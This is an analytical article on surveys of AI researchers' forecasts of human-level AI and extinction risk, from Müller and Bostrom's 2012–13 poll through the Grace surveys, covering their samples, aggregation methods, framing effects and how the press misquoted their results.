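# Surveys of AI researchers quoted as expert consensus: Müller and Bostrom (2014) and the Grace surveys (2016 to 2023)

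## Müller and Bostrom's poll and the first dispute over it, 2012–2016

Since the early 2010s, several research teams have polled people who work on artificial intelligence about when machines will match human abilities and what that would mean for humanity. The best known are the poll that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and a series that the researcher Katja Grace has led since 2016. Journalists and campaigners often quote the results as what "AI experts" think. Few readers can check a technical argument about future machines, so many rely instead on the claim that experts agree. To judge that claim, they need to know which experts answered and what they were asked. Even a perfect survey would measure only what AI researchers believe, not whether they can forecast their field decades ahead.

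The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is the ordinary average. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2500, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2131, because the one extreme answer raises the mean. The response rate is the share of people contacted who answered. A low rate does little harm unless the people who didn't answer think differently from those who did, in which case the result has non-response bias. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording the same question differently.

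### Four groups and a new definition

Müller and Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, emailed a one-page online questionnaire to four groups. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported 170 answers from 549 invitations. (A short version came out in 2014, which is why people often attach that year to the poll.)

The first group, PT-AI, had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists, and many were critical of large claims for AI. The AGI group had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012, mainly on artificial general intelligence, the project of building machines with broad, human-like ability. Müller and Bostrom described this group as committed to that project. EETN is the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. For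 TOP100, Müller and Bostrom took the 100 most-cited living AI authors from Microsoft Academic Search, a citation database.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year, 10% chance | Median year, 50% chance | Median year, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
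| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term Müller and Bostrom coined to avoid "human-level", "singularity" and other phrases that might put people off or tie the questionnaire to one camp. An HLMI is a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human". This is a lower bar than in Grace's surveys, where machines must do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

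The word "most" made the definition ambiguous. One anonymous respondent, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, pointed out that the target is easier to meet if "scientist" counts as one profession and harder if it counts as hundreds. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have spelled this out.

### The dates

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI. They had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their dates don't account for any chance they saw of a war or a collapse of research. The median year for a 50% probability was 2040 both overall and in the AGI group, and 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives "2040-2050", a range that covers all four groups' medians.

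The means were much later than the medians (2081 overall for the 50% mark) because respondents could choose years up to 5000 but none in the past. Respondents could also click "never". Seven did so for the 50% mark and 28, or 16.5%, for the 90% mark, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. The median of 2075 for the 90% mark therefore covers only respondents who thought that HLMI would become 90% likely at some point. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any date could only make that median later.

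In an opening question about promising research approaches, 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", more than four times the share who clicked "never" for the 50% date. Some of them may have left the dates blank, or respondents may not have thought hard about whether their answers were consistent. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer commented that he found it extremely hard to give answers "that go beyond mere guessing".

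The audience at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, had been far more doubtful. Organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. That target is harder than HLMI and the audience was different, so the difference in results is poor evidence that opinion had changed by 2012. It does suggest that answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

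Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon superintelligence would follow, meaning machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Assuming HLMI exists, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years and 75% within thirty. The medians were 15% and 90% in the AGI group, and 5% and 50% among the most-cited authors. In the abstract, Müller and Bostrom write that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That fairly reports the AGI group's view, but the most-cited authors thought it only as likely as not.

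### How the answers became "one in three"

The last main question was about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity, again assuming that HLMI will exist. Each respondent divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes. Müller and Bostrom calculated the mean for each outcome, although they had used medians for the headline dates.

| Group (mean probability, %) | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | On balance bad | More or less neutral | On balance good | Extremely good |
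|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 18 | 17 | 23 | 24 | 17 |
| AGI | 24 | 12 | 12 | 25 | 28 |
| EETN | 6 | 13 | 20 | 30 | 31 |
| TOP100 | 8 | 13 | 19 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 18 | 13 | 17 | 28 | 24 |

The two bad outcomes in the bottom row, 18% and 13%, add up to 31%. In the abstract, Müller and Bostrom described this as a chance of "about one in three" that the development turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

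The 31% figure is an average of probabilities, though it is easily misread as the share of experts predicting disaster. The average would be the same if everyone had answered 31%, or if a third of the respondents were nearly certain of a bad outcome and the rest saw almost no risk. It also combines existential catastrophe with "on balance bad" outcomes, which could be much milder. Several respondents mentioned unemployment and the concentration of wealth in their comments. The question was about HLMI, although in the abstract the figure directly follows a sentence about superintelligence.

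The pooled figure also combines groups whose answers differed. The two bad outcomes sum to 21% for the most-cited authors and 19% for the Greek association, but to 35% and 36% for the conference groups. The gap is proportionally wider for existential catastrophe alone, at 18% and 24% for the conference groups against 6% and 8% for the others. Müller and Bostrom noted this difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives only the pooled figure.

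The pooled figure gives more weight to the conferences because conference-goers were much more willing to answer. They received 36% of the invitations and supplied 68% of the answers. If each group were weighted by the number of people invited, the 31% would drop to about 25%. I would not call 25% a better estimate, since it uses the answers of 26 Greek researchers to represent the 250 who were invited. The "All" row doesn't describe any actual population of AI experts, since 42% of its respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence.

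The conference-goers may still have been right. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of 2014 discussion notes on Bostrom's work, reasonably suggests that people close to general AI might expect it sooner because they understand it better. The poll cannot show whether their forecasts came from better understanding or from self-selection.

### Who stayed away

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought high-level machine intelligence was unlikely, or a confused idea, would not bother to answer. Their letter to the most-cited authors asked for a response "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". It also said the results would go into a book subtitled "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", which may have put sceptics off. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused, saying "I wouldn't think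 of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median, and the one from PT-AI expected it earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had "no support" for the worry that non-respondents leaned towards later dates, though they acknowledged that the sample was tiny. This is very weak reassurance, because 25 of the 28 still did not respond, and people with Dreyfus's view would be among the least likely to do so. The comparison also covered only the dates, so it does not show whether non-response affected the 31% figure.

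Some sceptics did answer but objected to the survey. Tom Ziemke said the later questions forced people who doubt that HLMI will exist to assume that it will, which would make their answers hard to interpret. Mark Bishop suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample drew broadly on engineers who build AI.

Müller and Bostrom asked readers to take the results "with some grains of salt" and said they had aimed to gauge perceptions, not to make well-founded predictions. A few lines later, they wrote that the experts think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this was "reason enough" for research.

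### From Bostrom's book to the newspapers

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the poll only a few pages. He printed the median dates for all four groups, and his chart of long-run outcomes showed the most-cited authors beside the combined sample. He relabelled HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", a phrase the questionnaire had avoided. He disagreed with his respondents on two points, thinking that they put too little probability on late dates and that superintelligence would probably follow HLMI faster than they expected. He drew what he called a "weak conclusion" because the samples were small, selection was biased and the opinions were unreliable. He concluded that HLMI has a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, that the outcome could be anything from extremely good to human extinction, and that the topic deserves a closer look. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence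 seriously*, a review of the book, called this treatment of expert opinion "notably clear and level-headed", which seems right.

Press reports did not always keep this caution. A Bloomberg article in the NZ Herald introduced the figures as the "best predictions" of the AI research community. It warned that people are bad at predicting the future, but still said that "the brightest minds" in the field foresaw the end of human intellectual supremacy by midcentury.

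In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser instead quoted only the most-cited authors, who gave a 40% probability to an "on balance good" outcome and 8% to existential catastrophe. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, so he had no obvious motive to pick the calmer numbers. He also doubted that AI scientists, whose expertise is in building systems, are good at long-range forecasting. His article and Müller and Bostrom's abstract both give accurate figures from the same poll, but they would leave readers with quite different ideas of what experts fear.

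### Etzioni's counter-survey

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom's respondents were the wrong people to ask. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a rank reserved for researchers with long records of important work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41%. Of the four options, nobody chose within a decade, 7.5% chose between 10 and 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and 25% chose "never".

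Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He added the last two figures together and wrote that 92.5% of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. One fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never" (quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*).

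The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked only about timing and had inferred from the answers whether respondents saw a threat. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" in the survey, and his answer was presented as a sign that he was not worried. By that logic, they argued, people should also ignore any catastrophic risk from climate change that lies more than 25 years off. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had asked about harm, and more than half of the most-cited respondents gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome.

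Dafoe and Russell called the two surveys "entirely consistent", which was nearly right on timing. The most-cited authors in the earlier poll had given HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2050, and then gave only even odds of superintelligence within a further thirty years. People with those views would mostly tick "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's 2016 form, meaning after 2041. The form also allowed only one tick per person, so a fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have ticked the same option as one who saw no chance by then.

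The "never" answers are harder to reconcile. A quarter of the fellows chose that option, while only 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose it when asked when HLMI would have an even chance of existing. The fellows were asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than HLMI, and that could account for much of the gap. But the fellows may also have been more sceptical, and the two questionnaires differ in too many ways to tell. Dafoe and Russell's own best statistic also needs care, because "more than half" of the most-cited respondents means more than half of 29 people, which could be as few as 15.

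In his reply of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data. By then he disagreed with Bostrom largely about urgency. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, quoted him as saying that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" when looking 50 or 100 years ahead. The most-cited authors' median date for an even chance of HLMI was then 34 years away.

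## The Grace surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023: design and forecasts

Müller and Bostrom had combined four small groups, two of them conference audiences. Katja Grace and her colleagues instead wrote to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences, a population that is much easier to define. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the first round with three collaborators. One was Allan Dafoe, who disputed Etzioni's conclusions later that year.

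AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all the questions from 2016. The team invited a random half of the eligible authors, because another research team was surveying the other half. In 2023 they added four venues and paid each participant $50, after a pilot in which the offer of payment clearly raised the response rate. The invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views.

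The series, now called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), has two main milestones. The first is HLMI, in the stricter sense that covers every task. The second is full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both concern feasibility, not adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the forecasts from all three rounds.

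| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors sampled | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | Half of NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML, 2021 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 |
| Contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
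| Full automation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on full automation | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2023 figure for people contacted includes only working email addresses. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed.

To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each person a random selection of questions, so the last two rows of the table are a better guide to the strength of each forecast than the total number of respondents. Only 97 people answered the question behind the 2016 date for full automation, and as few as 24 answered the questions about some individual tasks that year. By 2023 each task had about 250 estimates.

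Other sources give slightly different figures for some of these forecasts. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 36.6 years away, or 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2025 article, gives 2060 and attributes the difference to small changes in code and data cleaning. The "120 years" often quoted from the 2016 survey for full automation is rounded from 122.

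AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, and the journal article published that month covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### From three answers to one date

No respondent ever saw the curve from which a date like 2047 comes. Grace's team built it in four steps.

1. Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. Someone might say that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 6 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 46.
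2. The analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points. The curve, F(t), gives the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, and choose the member of the family that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve.
3. They average the curves. For N respondents, the combined probability at year t is (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N. The result is the aggregate forecast.
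4. They read off the year in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

Here is an example with three invented respondents. Ann gives the milestone an even chance within 10 years, Ben within 20 and Carla within 200. Their fitted gamma curves have these values:

| Years from now | Ann | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 21% | 0% | 24% |
| 20 | 85% | 50% | 1% | 45% |
| 23 | 90% | 57% | 2% | 50% |
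| 40 | 99% | 85% | 5% | 63% |

The headline would be "50% within 23 years". Ben, the middle respondent, said 20 years, and the mean of the three 50% answers is 77 years. Averaging probabilities instead of years limits Carla's influence on the headline, which would have moved by less than a year if she had said 2,000 years. But she has a large influence on the later part of the curve. Even if Ann and Ben both reach 100%, the average is only 67%, so reaching 80% depends on Carla and takes until year 164.

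The method also lets the analysts include answers of "never", which Müller and Bostrom had dropped from their averages. In 2023, Grace's team entered these answers as 100 million years, which has almost the same effect on the average as a curve that stays at zero.

### How much the method matters

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to find out which of these choices affect the result. The shape of the curve mattered little, since the aggregate hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every point exactly. Some of the gamma fits are poor, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters and usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. For one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve showed 99.98%.

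The way of combining the curves matters much more. Adamczewski took the median probability at each year instead of the mean. In the invented example, the median would follow Ben's curve throughout, so the 80% date would fall from 164 years to 36. He also combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
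| Every task, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The combined forecast reaches a 50% chance in 2073, 26 years later than the usual headline date of 2047. The later date isn't necessarily a correction, because Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement, and "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean.

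Adamczewski is much more confident that a single combined forecast hides too much disagreement. In his combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. On the occupations question, answers for 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The combined forecast of a 50% chance by the early 22nd century is therefore mostly an average of two groups that disagree. Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He also found that people had reported the forecast for tasks, which gives a much earlier date, far more widely than the one for occupations.

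### The same question in different words

Grace's team asked for the three points in two ways. Half the respondents got the fixed-probabilities version and gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half got the fixed-years version and gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs should give answers that fit the same probability curve in either version.

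Answers to the two versions of the question differed widely. In 2023 the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities version gave 20 years for an even chance. The other half of respondents gave a median probability of only 30% at 20 years, and 50% only at 40 years. After curve-fitting, the even-chance dates were 17 and 34 years away, or 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives a combined date of 2047.

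They found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022 and call it systematic, but it doesn't hold for every question. Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked ten of the 2016 task questions and found that the fixed-years wording produced later forecasts for five, no difference for three and earlier forecasts for two.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much larger. In 2016 the even-chance date was 45 years away for all tasks and 122 years away for all occupations. In 2023 it was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

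These forecasts are hard to reconcile because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task that a surgeon or a salesperson does. Full automation of labour should then arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. The forecasts instead place it about 70 years after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

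*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents in 2016 expected their own job, AI researcher, to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. That is far later than their forecast of 45 years for every task, though those tasks presumably include AI research.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they cannot explain it, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider four specific jobs and then name one that would be among the last to go, which may have made them think about the jobs that are hardest to automate. (In 2023 the most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs.) Some people may also have thought about when employers would actually replace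 workers, although they were told to consider only feasibility. The difference in assumptions about disruption seems unlikely to explain the gap alone, since respondents would have to expect disruption severe enough to delay automation by decades. The other two explanations are more plausible, but the surveys didn't test them separately.

The team also made an indirect forecast by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, and extending that rate in a straight line. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

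Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016 those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. In 2023 the Asian-educated group still expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else.

### The shift between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then became 13 years earlier in the about fourteen months to October 2023. The equivalent date for full automation became 48 years earlier over the same months. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

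The shift reflects a real change of opinion among the surveyed researchers. The questions stayed nearly the same, so a change in wording can't explain it. Nor can the four added venues, whose authors' HLMI forecasts differed from those of NeurIPS and ICML authors by about a quarter of a year. When Grace and colleagues compared the two years using only the fixed-probabilities answers and a test that limits the influence of extreme values, they found a difference of 12.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4.

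The forecasts moved much less for nearer and more concrete goals. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the dates for a 50% chance moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, which is still later than the 2025 forecast in 2016. The 13-year change in the date for a 50% chance of HLMI is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two wordings of the question in 2023, so the direction of the shift is more informative than either date, since each round mixed the wordings in the same way.

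### How the task forecasts have fared

Many of the short-range forecasts can already be checked, unlike the long-range ones. In 2016 Grace's team asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. In February 2023 Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of them. By his estimate, the respondents' forecasts implied about nine by then.

| Task or job in the 2016 survey | Even chance by | Levermore's verdict, February 2023 |
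|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2022 | Not met |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | Met |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Met |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Not met |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | Not met |
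| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not assessed |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Not met |
| Produce publishable mathematical research | 2059 | Not met |

Levermore scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21, and would have done worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or later. Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well.

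That is a little generous, because giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. This comparison uses hindsight, and Levermore's rounding of the forecasts counts against the respondents, but they were still better at predicting how much AI would achieve than which tasks it would achieve. Of the eight tasks that the median respondent thought at least 50% likely by then, AI had achieved four. The other four were laundry and three video-game tasks. AI had also achieved six tasks that Levermore's method scored as only 10% likely, most of them involving language or code.

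Deciding whether a task has been met involves judgement. The survey defined a task as feasible if a well-resourced lab could achieve it within a year, whether or not any lab had tried. *atari early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that by this definition, beating professional testers at all Atari games was probably feasible well before the median date of 2026. Levermore, who looked for public demonstrations, marked the same task as unmet.

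As of December 2026, people routinely use chatbots for translation and school essays, so the forecast dates of 2024 and 2026 were about right or somewhat late. The date for truck driving has not yet passed, but respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016. When Levermore checked, the date for laundry had already passed without AI being able to do the task, and respondents in October 2023 still placed that milestone in the future.

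In 2023 the respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do each of these tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and produce a song that listeners could not tell from a real one by a popular musician. AI agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the website and the fine-tuning look achievable before 2028. The song is harder to judge because the standard is whether experienced listeners can tell the difference.

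The largest errors were in mathematics. 2050 now looks far too late as the date by which AI would have an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants. AFP (July 2026), in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest", reported that two Chinese companies' systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although that contest is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates.

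Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem without further human input within 27 years. Less than three years later, an OpenAI model did so by disproving a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026).

The 2016 question about mathematical research was stricter. It required AI to produce publishable theorems routinely and to choose for itself what to prove, whereas the OpenAI model settled a question that Erdős had already posed. Even so, the forecast of 2059 looks decades too late. In the fixed-probabilities version of the question, however, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing such research within ten years.

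## What the surveys said about extinction, and how it was quoted, 2022–2025

The Grace surveys also included questions about advanced AI's effects on humanity. By the spring of 2023, the answers were widely quoted as showing that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. One question in the 2022 survey had a median answer of 10%, but two others had a median of 5%, and none of the three was about extinction alone.

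### The wording and the results

As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, all respondents had to assume HLMI will exist and spread their probability over five long-run outcomes for humanity. The best was "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction was only an example, so a respondent could put probability on the worst option while thinking of another kind of disaster.

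AI Impacts added more specific questions in 2022 to find out what people meant by it. The questions all concern the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In one version, respondents gave the probability that AI advances of any kind would cause this outcome. In another, they gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. AI Impacts added a third version, with a limit of 100 years, in 2023. No respondent saw more than one version, and none of the three included an instruction to assume that HLMI will exist.

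| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any AI cause | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

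For the "extremely bad" option, Grace and colleagues report a mean of 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The mean was also 9% in 2016, and the median was 5% in all three surveys. In 2022, a quarter of respondents answered 0% and 48% gave at least 10%. Grace and colleagues show the means for the other three questions only on a chart.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. In 2022, the mean probabilities were 50% for the two good outcomes combined and 31% for the two bad ones. Müller and Bostrom had described the same 31% total as "about one in three".

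### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment was 10% when the question specified loss of control and 5% when it allowed any cause. The first can't be likelier than the second, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. Different random groups answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested two possible explanations, chance and the representativeness heuristic, which is people's tendency to find a specific, plausible story more likely than a vaguer statement that includes it.

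Chance was a good explanation when the groups had only 149 and 162 members. But the medians were the same in 2023, when the groups were far larger, which somewhat supports the second explanation.

The difference between the medians, 5% for any cause and 10% for loss of control, is also smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer at least 10%. In 2023, 47% did so for any cause and 51% for loss of control. If the two groups had held identical views, a gap of four points in either direction would still appear about one time in ten. These shares therefore summarize the answers better than the medians do. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction.

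(One sentence in the 2025 journal article has "greater than 10%" in place of "at least 10%". That must be a slip, because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would be above 10%.)

### How the numbers spread

AI Impacts published the 2022 results that August and later listed ten notable pieces that had cited them, including five in *The New York Times*. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, used the 10% figure in a talk to heads of institutions and media organisations in three American cities. The Center's web page for the talk, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists the figure as the first takeaway.

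Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also made the claim in *The New York Times* on 24 March 2023, the date of that page. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), they asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone. Raskin used the same comparison in an NBC interview, partly transcribed in a forum post called *Video Link*.

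The 2023 survey prompted a new round of coverage. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines of early January 2024 as versions of the same claim, that there was a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. The coverage included IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*, the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, and an article in Business Insider.

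A later example is *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

| Source | Claim | Question behind it | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Humane Technology | Half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of extinction through loss of control | Inability to control, 2022 | Median 10%, 162 answers |
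| Harari and colleagues | Half of more than 700 people gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment | Apparently inability to control, 2022 | Median 10%, 162 answers |
| *Video Link* (NBC) | "Nearly half" gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome like extinction | Five outcomes, 2022 | 48% of 559 |
| IT Brew | Experts "only offered an average estimate of 5%" for extinction | Any AI cause, 2023 | Median 5%, for extinction or disempowerment |
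| IFLScience | The "mean prediction" for extinction or disempowerment was 5% | Any AI cause, 2023 | Median 5% |
| Business Insider | Almost 58% put extremely bad outcomes at "around 5%" | Five outcomes, 2023 | 58% gave at least 5% |
| Washington Examiner | Most respondents saw a 5% or greater chance of an extinction-level event | Five outcomes, 2023 | 58% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
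| If Anyone Builds It | 48% of 738 conference attendees gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome | Five outcomes, 2022 | 48% of 559 authors |

NBC's version is close to the survey result, and the Washington Examiner's is fairly close. The others changed the meaning in various ways.

The talk's claim about half of "AI researchers" generalises from half of the 162 people who answered one question, in a survey that 17% of those contacted took. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, replied that the claim "isn't true". That is too strong, because the claim would be roughly right if the people who didn't answer held similar views. The fair objection is that the survey doesn't establish the claim. Time's 2024 profile *Katja Grace* went further with another result, saying that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research. In the 2023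 survey, 70% wanted society to give this research more priority than it had at the time.

Harari and colleagues were more careful than the talk's web page, since they referred to "those surveyed" and kept the words about disempowerment. But they left out that the question was about losing control of AI, so a reader would take their figure for the answer to the broader question, which had a median of 5%. AI Impacts had reported the two medians one after the other. The essay also implied that all 700 or so respondents had answered the question, and described them as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although Grace's team had sampled conference authors wherever they worked.

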